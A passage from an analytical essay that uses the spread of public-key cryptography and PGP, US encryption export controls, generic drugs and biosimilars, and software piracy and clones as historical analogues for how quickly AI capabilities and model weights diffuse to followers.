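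Diffie and Hellman's rediscovery of public-key cryptography shows unusually clearly how long followers take without any help, because they did not know that anyone had already found a solution. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had stolen documents when it built its atomic bomb, and it knew that a bomb could work. AI companies usually announce what their models can do, so their rivals start with more information than Diffie and Hellman had.

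Progress was also faster in public research. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical encryption method, while outside researchers took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's proposal to RSA. Ellis said he had to leave the practical methods to others because he was weak in number theory, and publication put the problem in front of many more mathematicians. This is only one comparison, though, and there is also a selection problem, because any GCHQ discoveries that nobody has repeated may still be secret, and their lags would be much longer.

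### How PGP left the United States

RSA had been public for 14 years before ordinary people had a convenient free program that used it. Early personal computers were slow at arithmetic with the large numbers RSA requires, and MIT held an American patent on the method. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email and files. His friends posted it online to bulletin boards and discussion groups, and people abroad had copies within days.

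American law treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Customs officials investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of PGP, from 1993 until the case closed without charges in January 1996. By then, foreign users no longer depended on American copies of the program. Volunteers had released PGP 2.0 from Amsterdam and Auckland in September 1992, about 15 months after the original, so developers outside the United States could maintain and improve it.

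Zimmermann's supporters also found a legal way to export the code. The controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version, corrected the scanning errors and released an international edition, so no one else had to repeat the tedious work.

### Export controls and the Bernstein case

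The American controls had worked reasonably well at first. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the new academic research. The NSA also warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break export rules. Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began talking to academics instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited national security review of research.

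This agreement broke down as banks, shops and software companies came to need encryption. In the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1997 a student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 computers. The next year, a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A 128-bit key, which American customers could already buy, was far beyond either method.

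The law also treated identical code differently depending on whether it was printed or stored on a disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* to be exported without a licence but required one for a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, and officials said he would need a licence. He challenged the whole licensing system in a 1995 lawsuit, arguing that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

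A federal judge agreed in 1996, and so did two of three appeals judges in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case therefore produced no binding appeals ruling, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

The government had already begun to relax its rules. In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. For two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery, which would let officials obtain a user's key. Few customers wanted key recovery. In January 2000 the government allowed the export of retail products with keys of any length after a single review. Programmers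 could post published source code online if they told the government where to find it.

Vermeer credits the change to legislation and the free-speech cases. Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much, because American companies had been losing sales to foreign competitors.

### What the two censuses counted

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues tried to count those competitors by searching the web, reading trade magazines and asking for information on mailing lists. By May 1999 they had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, compared with 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used one of five strong methods. Many others still used an American standard with 56-bit keys, which the purpose-built machine could already break.

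Americans for Computer Privacy, which opposed the controls, paid for part of this research, and the increase since 1997 may partly reflect a more thorough search. The count is still good evidence that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption, because even if half of the 167 products were worse than advertised, more than 80 would remain.

In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated a 1999 survey and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had the most after the United States, with 112. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source.

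The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 doesn't show that encryption became harder to get, because both numbers are lower bounds and very few products appear in both lists. Schneier and colleagues think fewer products were needed once anyone could download the best ones from anywhere. They also show that an open-source program is hard to withdraw. The anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, but developers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued with their own versions.

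The 1999 census counted the products that existed, so it can't show how many there would have been without controls. Schneier and colleagues therefore go too far in saying it showed that controls did nothing to reduce availability. The census also didn't measure how many people used the products, and one popular browser with encryption switched on may protect more people than a thousand obscure programs.

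### Whether the controls delayed use

There is good evidence that the controls weakened popular products. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American software companies from improving security. They also describe Brokat, a German company that won half of Europe's internet banking market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers. The banks obtained strong encryption, but they had to find a specialist supplier first.

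Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption and slowed its use in the United States, but that motivated users could still get it. The controls also had effects long after 2000 because some systems kept the option of weak export-grade encryption, which left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2015 and 2023.

Encrypted web traffic gives a rough idea of how much of the delay was due to the controls. In 1994 Netscape introduced HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic so that no one between a browser and a website can read or change what they send each other. In 2015 only 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that most desktop browsing in Chrome and Firefox used it by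 February 2017. By the end of that year, 66% of page loads in Firefox did, according to the digital rights group EFF (2017). The share in Chrome reached 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off.

The date when most page loads became encrypted depends on the measure. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who search on Google, which is encrypted, and each visit the same nine unencrypted sites from the results. If one opens every result in a new tab, 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. If the other uses the back button to return to Google between sites, the figure is 50%. Different measures might move the date by a year or two, but the lag would still be over twenty years.

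Export controls covered only the first five or six of those years. Most browsing was still unencrypted 15 years after the government relaxed the controls, so other obstacles must explain most of the delay. *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018) describes several. In 1995 Netscape charged $1,495 for a basic server and $5,000 for one that could handle secure card payments. Encryption slowed pages down. Websites also had to buy certificates to prove their identity, and installing them was awkward. Each encrypted site generally needed its own internet address. A 2003 standard removed that need, but ten years later 41% of Android devices still ran versions that didn't support it.

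Demand was weak as well, because most site owners thought only payments and passwords needed protection. In October 2010 a free tool called Firesheep let anyone on a café's shared wireless network take over other people's Facebook accounts. Facebook offered full encryption three months later. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance persuaded many engineers that every page should be encrypted. Let's Encrypt, a service that issues free certificates automatically, opened fully in 2016, and browsers began to label unencrypted pages as insecure.

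Most users never chose whether to encrypt their web connections. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues) reports that only about two million Firefox users ever turned on a mode that requires encryption, and about a third of them turned it off again. By contrast, Google switched nearly all Gmail users to encrypted connections when it made encryption the default in January 2010. In October 2026, Chrome began showing all users a prompt by default before opening an unencrypted public site, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026).

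Default settings also explain why poorer countries did not always lag behind. Felt and colleagues had expected less encryption in emerging markets, but India's share was slightly higher than Germany's. A user in India gets the same encrypted Gmail as a user in Germany, without buying equipment or learning a skill. AI can spread the same way when a company adds a model to a product people already use.

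The long adoption lag is much less useful for forecasting misuse, because a criminal who wanted to hide messages in 1992 could download PGP without waiting for banks, advertisers and phone makers to adopt encryption.

### From published code to published weights

American export law generally exempts information that is already public. Encryption software in electronic form was a deliberate exception until 2000. The government's rules for AI weights exempted public weights from the start.

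In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold no open-weight model was then known to have exceeded. The rule exempted published weights of any size and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models under control.

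The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether such a control would slow diffusion.

China's commerce ministry proposed a similar exemption on 16 October 2026, in a draft list of export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

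These exemptions make sense for files that are already public, since a licence requirement can't recall them. But they leave a large gap if the purpose is to stop proliferation. Under the American rule, a company might have needed permission to send weights to one foreign customer, but it could have published them without permission.

A government could try to close the gap by requiring permission before publication, and an American company might then make Bernstein's argument. That argument would be weaker for weights than for source code. Judges protected code partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. Vermeer still thinks governments might find open-source AI as hard to restrict as open-source cryptography.

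### A better guide than nuclear weapons?

One argument for treating cryptography as a better guide to AI than nuclear weapons is that encryption programs and AI models share several properties that uranium lacks. Both are software that takes skill to create but almost no effort to copy, and both become easier to run as computers improve. Both also have large commercial markets, which give companies a reason to oppose controls, and enthusiasts who believe in publishing their work. Vermeer accepts part of the comparison and warns governments against relying on control over the distribution of software or weights, but thinks nuclear history would be relevant if dangerous AI continues to need scarce hardware.

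Strong cryptography is a good comparison for model weights that are already public. PGP crossed borders within days, and Meta's LLaMA weights leaked within a week of their limited release. But AI models need more hardware than PGP, which ran on an ordinary home computer, so fewer people can use the most capable models at once.

Cryptography is a poor guide to how easily others can reproduce an AI capability. The RSA method fits on a page, and a programmer can use that page to write a working version on any computer, so publishing the method gave others the capability. A paper that explains how a company trained a leading AI model gives them much less, because they still have to pay for a costly training run. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed time and mathematical talent to match Cocks, but not a data centre. Controls on chips can delay a follower in AI, but the NSA had no comparable material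 to control.

AI models also go out of date faster than encryption methods. RSA is still in use almost fifty years after its publication, and a user with well-made software and a long enough key is about as safe from eavesdroppers as a government. A leak of model weights ends the leader's advantage only until its next model, whereas losing control of an encryption method could end it for good.

The usefulness of encryption depends on whether other people use it too. A person can't send a PGP message to someone who doesn't have PGP, and a browser can't use HTTPS with a website that doesn't support it. This helps explain why encryption took so long to become widely used. One person can use a copied AI model without anyone else's cooperation, so solitary uses of AI may spread much faster than encryption did.

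Governments may also try harder to control AI. Encryption mainly protects its users, and the American government relaxed its controls when their commercial cost became too high. Vermeer thinks the national security risks from spreading encryption were probably smaller than those being discussed for AI. If a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, a government might accept a much larger cost to stop its release. The failure of encryption controls in the 1990s is weak evidence that governments would give up controlling AI as quickly.

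## Generic drugs and biosimilars

A generic drug contains the same active chemical as the original, while a biosimilar is a close but inexact copy of a biologic, a large molecule made by living cells. Generics are cheap to develop and usually take most of the original's sales within a year. Biosimilars cost tens of times as much to develop, and far fewer companies make them.

Generic drugs and biosimilars usually have to wait for patents to expire, so their launch dates reflect patent law as well as rivals' ability to make them. India granted no patents on drug products between 1972 and 2005, so its record helps to separate the effect of patents from that of technical ability.

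### Making the same molecule

Most pills contain small molecules, whose structure chemists can determine exactly. A drug's patent must also describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to use it. A rival therefore knows what to make, but still has to find a practical way to make it.

The rival also has to show that its tablet delivers the chemical to the body in the same way, because the other ingredients can change how quickly a tablet dissolves. In a typical bioequivalence study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the original on one occasion and the copy on another. Researchers take blood samples for hours after each dose and compare the two tablets on total exposure to the drug and peak concentration.

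For each measure, let R be the copy's average divided by the original's. The 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, is

R × exp(± t × s × √(2/n)),

where n is the number of volunteers, s measures how much the result varies within one person from one occasion to the next, and t is about 1.7 for a study of this size. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the whole interval to lie between 80% and 125%. With 24 volunteers, s = 0.2 and R = 95%, the interval runs from 86% to 105%, and the copy passes. If R is 85%, it runs from 77% to 94%, and the copy fails even though 85% is itself within the limits. The limits look lopsided, but 125% is 1 divided by 80%, so the result is the same whichever drug is on top of the fraction.

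The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made this test the main clinical requirement for American generics. The act lets a generic maker rely on the original maker's safety and efficacy trials and prepare its application before the patents expire. The FDA's Orange Book lists approved drugs with codes that show which are bioequivalent to the original, according to *Therapeutic equivalence*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. Pharmacists can generally substitute a matching generic without asking the doctor. Developing a generic usually takes three to five years and costs a few million dollars.

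### Making a similar protein

JD Supra's *FDA Moves to Streamline Biosimilar Development* describes biologics, such as antibodies and other therapeutic proteins, as large, complex molecules produced in living systems. To make an antibody, a company inserts genes into cells, picks one cell that produces the antibody well, and grows its descendants in tanks. The cells fold the protein and attach sugars to it. The pattern of sugars depends on the cells, their nutrients and the conditions in the tank. This pattern can affect how the drug behaves in the body.

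A rival can buy the finished drug and work out its protein sequence, but that doesn't give it the original maker's cells or production records. It has to develop its own cell line and adjust the process until the product is close enough. American law therefore requires a biosimilar to be highly similar to the original rather than identical, with no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. The Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act, which Congress passed in 2010, created this route and gave original makers 12 years before the FDA could approve a biosimilar.

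The original drug can change too. According to the Biosimilars Council's *Understanding Science Behind Streamlined Biosimilar Development* (2026), brand-name makers change their manufacturing, sometimes even the cell line, and regulators rarely ask them to repeat efficacy trials. The council represents biosimilar makers and has an interest in lighter testing, but its point is reasonable. If laboratory comparisons can show that a brand's new version matches its old one, they should also be useful for judging a rival's version.

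Estimates of the cost of a biosimilar are roughly consistent. *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that studies comparing how the body handles the biosimilar and the original drug cost about $40 million, or 30% of the total, which implies a total of about $130 million. *Biosimilars, the healthcare hero in danger*, sponsored content on Axios, gives $100 million to $300 million for development and manufacturing.

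| | Generic | Biosimilar |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival makes | The same active molecule | A similar protein |
| American route | 1984 act | 2010 act |
| Development cost | A few million dollars | $100 million to $300 million |
| Development time | Three to five years | Five to eight years |
| Number approved in the US | More than 30,000 | 86 by January 2026 |
| Share of its market | About 90% of non-biologic prescriptions | 23% of the biologics market |

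The time for biosimilars comes from Pharmacy Times' *FDA, HHS Move to Accelerate Biosimilar Approvals*, and the generic share comes from an opinion article by American health officials for Fox News. The approval counts exaggerate the contrast between generics and biosimilars, because the generic count includes many companies' versions of the same drugs and the approval route for generics is 26 years older.

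Mansfield found that imitating a commercial product cost 65% as much as developing the original. The share is far lower even for a biosimilar, because a new drug often costs more than a billion dollars to develop, including failed candidates, and a company that copies it doesn't have to search for a drug that works or repeat most of the trials.

Developing a biosimilar still costs enough to limit which biologics attract a rival. Suppose a biologic sells for $200 million a year, and a biosimilar maker wins a fifth of the volume at half the price. Its revenue would be $20 million a year, so it would need six and a half years to recover $130 million in development costs, before counting the cost of production. If a generic maker won a fifth of the volume of a pill with the same sales, at a quarter of the price, it would recover its $3 million development cost in under four months.

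According to a document published by the Senate HELP Committee, only 12 biosimilars are in development for 118 biologics that will lose patent protection within a decade. Market size can't be the whole explanation, because 27% of biologics with sales above $500 million also have no biosimilar in development, according to the US health department's fact sheet *Bringing Lower-Cost Biosimilar Drugs to American Patients*.

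### After the copy goes on sale

When several companies launch generics of a popular pill, the brand commonly loses 80% or more of its prescriptions within a year. Prices fall as more makers enter. Lanjouw (1997), in *The Introduction of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in India*, cites a report that the first American generic of a drug sold for 30% less than the brand and later ones for 75% less. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* estimates that the generics approved in 2022 saved $18.9 billion within 12 months. By comparison, HHS estimates that all biosimilars together saved $20 billion in 2024.

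AbbVie sells the original adalimumab, an antibody for arthritis and other inflammatory diseases, as Humira, which the FDA first approved at the end of 2002. The FDA approved Amgen's biosimilar, Amjevita, in September 2016. Amgen began selling it in Europe in October 2018, but in the United States only in January 2023, more than six years after the FDA approved it.

The main reason was AbbVie's patent thicket, a large collection of overlapping patents. Law professors Sean Tu and Ana Santos Rutschman, quoted in The National Memo, explain that a thicket raises a rival's legal costs and can force it into a settlement that delays its launch. Amgen and the other makers settled with AbbVie and accepted 2023 launch dates.

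Several more biosimilars followed that summer, some at list prices about 85% below Humira's, but together they had only about 2% of the American market at the end of the year. Pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that decide which drugs many insurers cover, were receiving large rebates from AbbVie and had little reason to drop Humira. In April 2024 one of the largest, CVS Caremark, removed Humira from its main lists of covered drugs, and the biosimilars' share rose to around a fifth by the end of the year. Axios' *FDA looks to boost biosimilars to lower drug costs* (2026) also describes a slow start followed by some improvement.

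Adalimumab may be an unusually bad case. HHS reports that biosimilars sell on average for half of what the brand cost when they launched, and doctors have adopted some cancer biosimilars much faster. But the adalimumab case shows that a technically adequate, much cheaper copy can have almost no effect for a year if the people who choose between products gain from keeping the original. PharmaBoardroom's *2026*, which gives the generic industry's view, says that benefit managers can delay the adoption of biosimilars during their first year, even when they are priced 80% lower.

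### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop asking for comparative efficacy studies of biosimilars in many cases. In these studies, some patients take the biosimilar and others take the original drug, and researchers check whether both groups do equally well. The FDA estimates that the studies take one to three years and cost $24 million on average, and says they are generally worse than laboratory tests at detecting differences between the two drugs. This is because patients respond so differently to the same drug that a small difference between two proteins is easy to miss.

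The proposal is a draft guidance, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025). According to RAPS, it sets three conditions for skipping the efficacy study. Both products must come from clonal cell lines (the descendants of a single cell), be highly purified and be suitable for detailed laboratory analysis. Scientists must generally understand how the original's measurable features relate to its efficacy. Comparing the levels of the two drugs in people's bodies must be feasible and clinically relevant. Drugs that act locally, such as those injected into the eye, may still need an efficacy study.

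On 9 March 2026, the FDA went further and proposed letting companies compare their biosimilar with a version of the original drug approved abroad, without an additional study of the American version, if they justify this scientifically. According to Al-Faruque, this could save up to half the cost of studies of drug levels, or about $20 million. The FDA also withdrew its 2015 guidance on proving similarity because it no longer reflected the agency's thinking.

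Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, had expected a final version of the October guidance within three to six months. Ten months after the guidance came out, the change was still in progress, according to An Da-ha's August 2026 report for the Korean news site Newsway. The FDA was also trying to remove or relax the legal distinction between ordinary biosimilars and interchangeable ones, which pharmacists can substitute as they do generics.

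Estimates of the benefit vary widely. FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs* cites an FDA estimate that dropping efficacy studies could save up to $150 million and two to four years. The dollar figure is about six times the average cost the FDA had given for such a study, so it must apply to exceptional cases or include other savings. Makary projected that development time would fall by half, which would still leave two and a half to four years.

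*Biosimilars* (2026), an opinion article in the Generics and Biosimilars Initiative Journal, calls the FDA's plan to cut comparative efficacy studies a radical departure from established regulatory science and objects to treating complex biologics like simple generics. The two do differ, but the FDA can accept that and still drop a trial that reveals little. Its October draft keeps both the laboratory comparison and the study of drug levels, and the dispute is mainly about how far those can be trusted. *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that biosimilar makers want laboratory comparison to become the default, while the association of brand-name companies disagrees.

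Easier testing also leaves patent barriers in place. In an article reprinted by the health magazine POZ, industry officials said the US patent office was making it harder for biosimilars to reach the market just as the FDA was making it easier.

### India before product patents

Zarxio, the first American biosimilar, shows why launch dates are hard to interpret. It reached patients 24 years after the FDA approved the original drug, Neupogen, in 1991. For the first 19 of those years, the United States had no approval route for biosimilars. Zarxio's maker, Sandoz, had already won European approval for the same product in 2009, so technical difficulty can explain very little of the American delay.

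India offers a better test. Its Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in 1972, ended patents on drug products. A company could still patent a manufacturing process, but for no more than seven years. Indian companies could therefore copy any new drug as soon as they found a process they were allowed to use.

Lanjouw lists 24 drugs that were among India's best-selling brands in 1993 and still under patent in Europe. For 11 of them, she gives the exact years of first launch anywhere in the world and of approval or launch in India. The table shows seven of these 11.

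| Drug | Main use | First launch | India | Lag in years | European patent expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cefaclor | Infections | 1979 | 1991 | 12 | 1994 |
| Captopril | High blood pressure | 1980 | 1985 | 5 | 1997 |
| Ranitidine | Ulcers | 1981 | 1985 | 4 | 1997 |
| Aciclovir | Herpes | 1981 | 1988 | 7 | 1995 |
| Norfloxacin | Infections | 1984 | 1988 | 4 | 1998 |
| Ciprofloxacin | Infections | 1986 | 1989 | 3 | 2001 |
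| Cefuroxime axetil | Infections | 1988 | 1990 | 2 | 1997 |

The median lag from first launch to a generic was five years for all 11 drugs. The European patents expired a median of 15 years after first launch, so a company that had to wait for them to expire would have released its generic about ten years later. On these figures, patents could account for roughly two-thirds of that 15-year wait.

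Developing the chemical process probably took two years or less of the five in the typical case. India's drug regulator estimated that testing and approval took about three years for the first applicant, and executives told Lanjouw that they usually waited to see whether a drug was succeeding abroad before they invested much in a process. When Glaxo launched ranitidine in India as Zantac, it already faced seven Indian competitors.

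Cefaclor took much longer because it was hard to make. Eli Lilly's production route was long and complex, and the company's research president thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would find a legal way around its patents. The Indian company Ranbaxy found one after spending three years and $20 million. A Ranbaxy executive said that Lilly had patented 56 processes and Ranbaxy had found the 57th. So even a follower that knows a molecule's exact structure can find it hard to manufacture. But Ranbaxy's project took only three of the 12 years.

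These data have several weaknesses. For most of the drugs, the Indian date is the year of regulatory approval, and the applicant may have been a subsidiary of the original maker. The list contains only drugs that sold well in India, so it leaves out any that Indian companies tried and failed to copy. All 11 are small molecules, and Lanjouw left open whether biotechnology drugs, which are harder to copy, would be copied as quickly. Patent law was also not the only reason Indian companies grew from less than a quarter of the domestic market in 1970 to 80% of finished medicines in 1991, because India supported them with import restrictions and tariffs.

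When India began to grant product patents again in 2005, the effect was small at first. *The Market Impacts Of Pharmaceutical Product Patents In Developing Countries* compared drugs whose patent applications Indian officials decided on at different times, and found that a patent raised a drug's price by 3–6% on average and had little effect on the quantity sold. Prices rose more for newer drugs and for those that only one company was making when the new system began. This suggests that a patent has less effect on price when several companies already make the drug.

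Drugs sometimes reach a country late mainly because of prices there, rather than chemistry or patents. Bayer at first chose not to launch its ciprofloxacin in India because it thought the price was too low, and Ranbaxy launched the drug instead. Companies also worried that regulators in richer countries would use a low Indian price to demand discounts. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman found that companies launched nearly 40% of new drugs in ten countries or fewer. The cholesterol drug lovastatin reached Egypt 12 years after its American approval. A forecaster who saw only that a country lacked a drug might wrongly conclude that nobody there could make it.

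### Copied weights and new training runs

Copying an AI model's weights resembles making a generic drug, because the follower gets the same thing as the original and can rely on others' tests of it. Reproducing a model with a new training run resembles making a biosimilar, because the follower can see what the original does but lacks the data and methods that produced it, and so can only aim for a similar result. Two training runs can produce models with similar test scores but entirely different weights, much as two cell lines can make slightly different versions of a protein.

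The model predicts that many followers will appear and the price will fall quickly when an exact copy is cheap, but that only a few will appear, and will choose the most profitable targets, if each must build its own process. We should likewise expect many more organisations to run a published AI model than to train one equal to it. We can't estimate how many more from the drug figures, because the cost of a training run changes much faster than the cost of a biosimilar.

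The generic-drug model understates how easy AI weights are to copy. A generic maker needs raw materials, a factory and a workable process, which can be hard to find, as cefaclor shows, and every pill costs money to make. Copying weights requires no manufacturing, although running them takes chips. A computer can also confirm within minutes that two files are identical, whereas checking a generic drug can take 24 volunteers.

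Biosimilar timelines are too long to apply directly to AI because of regulation. Much of a biosimilar's cost and time goes on proving similarity to a regulator, and Makary thinks half the time is avoidable. An AI developer generally needs no official finding that its model matches a rival's. It can release the model when it chooses, and users can compare the two the same day. Using the five to eight years of a biosimilar project to estimate the length of an AI training run would therefore include several years of work that AI developers don't have to do.

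AI also has no formal standard for equivalence, which makes it harder to say when a follower has caught up. A biosimilar must have no clinically meaningful differences from the original, while an AI developer can choose the tests on which its model looks best. For instance, CAISI found a different lag for GLM-5.2 when it measured hacking than when it measured overall ability.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that a biosimilar maker has to match the original drug without improving on it. A protein that worked noticeably better would not qualify as a biosimilar and would need full trials as a new drug. AI developers have no reason to stop once they match a competitor, and the first rival to catch up with GPT-3 did so with a better model.

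A closer comparison for such a rival is a different drug for the same disease. Patents on one molecule don't prevent a competitor from selling another that works in a similar way. Ranitidine came out about five years after cimetidine, the first successful ulcer drug of its type, and went on to outsell it. By Lanjouw's dates, enalapril also followed captopril after four years, famotidine followed ranitidine after three, and ciprofloxacin followed norfloxacin after two.

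These pairs are hand-picked successes, and the followers had probably begun their research before the leader's launch. Still, two to five years is a much better starting estimate of how long independent AI developers will take to catch up than the 15 years that a patent protected a single molecule. Even two to five years is probably too long, because those drugs had to go through trials in patients, and AI rivals have often caught up within months.

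Legal delay also works differently in AI. A drug patent publishes the invention and expires on a known date, so generic makers can prepare before it expires and enter the market together. A company that keeps its weights secret publishes much less, and its advantage has no set end date. If a government restricts a model after many people have downloaded it, the restriction may have little effect, as happened when India introduced patents late on drugs that several companies already made. It would also bind only people within that government's reach. Indian companies exported copies of patented drugs to countries that did not grant patents on them, and weights are much easier to send abroad than medicines.

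## Commercial software

Commercial programs, like AI weights, cost almost nothing to copy. Users made exact copies without paying, a practice known as piracy. Competitors wrote clones, new programs that behave like the original. Many vendors responded by hosting their programs, which means running them on their own servers and selling access.

Pirating software resembles copying a model's weights, cloning software resembles reproducing a model, and a hosted program resembles a closed model. Pirates had a working copy of Windows 7 before it went on sale, while well-known clones appeared one to twenty years after the originals.

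### Buyers and pirates

Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995), in *Software piracy*, estimated how many people in Britain used illegal copies of word processors and spreadsheets between 1987 and 1992. Nobody records illegal copies, so they inferred the number from monthly sales.

In their model, N people own a suitable computer. Of these, X have bought the program and Y have a pirate copy, so N − X − Y people could still get it. Each month advertising persuades a fraction a of them to buy. Existing users persuade others, some of whom buy and some of whom copy:

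new buyers = [a + α(b₁X + b₂Y)/N] × (N − X − Y)

new pirates = (1 − α) × (b₁X + b₂Y)/N × (N − X − Y).

Here b₁ and b₂ measure how persuasive buyers and pirates are, and α is the share of persuaded people who pay. The shape of the sales curve provides indirect evidence of piracy. In the model, pirates account for the difference when sales grow faster than the known buyers could explain, or level off while many computer owners still haven't bought the program. The table gives the British estimates as reported in *Variable marginal propensities to pirate and the diffusion of computer software* (Waters, 2013).

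| | Word processors | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of advertising, a | 0.0002 | 0.00069 |
| Influence of buyers, b₁ | 0.135 | 0.0976 |
| Influence of pirates, b₂ | 0.135 | 0.104 |
| Share who pay, α | 0.144 | 0.121 |

Suppose a million people own computers, 50,000 have bought a word processor and 300,000 have pirated it. With these estimates, about 4,600 people buy it in the next month and 26,300 pirate it. Pirates persuaded about 3,800 of the new buyers, or 83%.

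Givon and colleagues similarly concluded that six of every seven users had pirate copies, and that pirates were responsible for more than 80% of new buyers. But the second result follows almost automatically from the first. If pirates are about as persuasive as buyers and make up six-sevenths of users, they will account for nearly six-sevenths of the persuasion.

Waters reanalysed the same sales data and allowed for legal sales being unusually low when piracy is unusually high. In this version, word-processor pirates persuaded almost nobody and mainly displaced sales. The result for spreadsheets held up. Waters prefers this version because it fits the data slightly better, but the margins of error on its estimates of influence are larger than the estimates themselves. We therefore can't tell from the sales figures whether piracy helped or hurt word-processor companies.

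In 1997 Givon, Mahajan and Muller suggested that Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet may have beaten Lotus 1-2-3 partly because Microsoft tolerated more piracy. If so, a company can gain from copies it isn't paid for, and this may be one reason some AI developers give away their models' weights.

### Later measurements of piracy

The most widely cited piracy rates come from BSA, a trade group for software companies. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) estimates that 42% of the software on the world's personal computers was unlicensed in 2011, 43% in 2013, 39% in 2015 and 37% in 2017. In 2017 the rate was 15% in the United States, 21% in Britain and 66% in China.

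The research company IDC produced these figures for BSA. It used surveys to estimate how many programs people had installed, subtracted the number they had acquired legally, and counted the rest as unlicensed. An error in either number changes the piracy rate. For example, with an estimated 100 million programs installed and 63 million acquired legally, the rate is 37%. If people had installed only 90 million, it would be 30%. BSA also had an interest in showing that piracy was a serious problem.

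Britain's 21% is a share of all installed software, including free programs, while the six in seven that Givon and colleagues estimated is a share of the users of two expensive kinds of program. Piracy in Britain may therefore have fallen by much less than the two figures suggest.

In *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy*, Athey and Stern (2015) measured piracy more directly. They were consulting researchers at Microsoft, which gave them anonymous records from 10 million computers that had checked their Windows 7 licences in 2011 and 2012. Just over 25% of these computers used pirate copies. The true share was probably higher, because people with pirate copies may have avoided the update service that ran the check. The figure also leaves out large organisations with their own Microsoft contracts.

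The records and news reports also show how quickly pirates got a working copy. About 2,500 people had worked on Windows 7 for several years. About three months before it went on sale in October 2009, Microsoft gave computer makers the product keys that activate it. Lenovo's key leaked online within days. Within weeks, websites were explaining how to download and activate the most expensive edition, so pirates could use Windows 7 before paying customers could.

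Microsoft responded by turning desktops black for people who used the Lenovo key and showing them a warning every 30 minutes. Websites then explained how to disable this. Twelve keys accounted for over 90% of the piracy that Athey and Stern observed, but they doubted that blocking those keys would help much, since pirates could switch to others. They also found no evidence that piracy fell when countries blocked The Pirate Bay, the largest source of pirated files.

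Piracy was more common where legal institutions were weaker. Once Athey and Stern controlled for this and for internet access, a country's income had no clear relationship with its piracy rate.

People who pirated Windows 7 usually took Ultimate, the most advanced edition, and nearly 70% of all copies of Ultimate were pirated. Someone who copies AI weights has the same reason to choose the best model available, but larger models cost more to run, so some people may choose a smaller one.

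### How long clones took

| Original | Clone or rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| VisiCalc, October 1979 | Lotus 1-2-3, January 1983 | 3 years 3 months |
| IBM PC BIOS, August 1981 | Compaq's version, November 1982 | 1 year 3 months |
| Unix, 1971 | Linux, September 1991 | About 20 years |

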